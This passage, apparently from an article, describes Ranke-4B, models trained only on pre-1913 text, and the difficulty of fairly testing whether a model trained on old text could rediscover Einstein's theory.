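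Researchers have started to build models from old text, although for other purposes. A group at the University of Zurich made Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters each, to study how people in the past saw the world. The earliest version was trained only on text written before the end of 1913, so its training data contains nothing about the First World War. These models were trained on about 80 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of what Llama 3 used, and are too small to be a serious attempt at Hassabis's test.

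A serious attempt would be hard to run fairly. A modern introduction to an old book could give the answer away, and so could questions from people who know what Einstein found, including the experts who write today's training tasks.

There is also far less text from before 1911 than there is today, so a model might fail either because it can't invent a theory or because it had too little training data. But Einstein had the same texts available and could have read only a tiny part of them.
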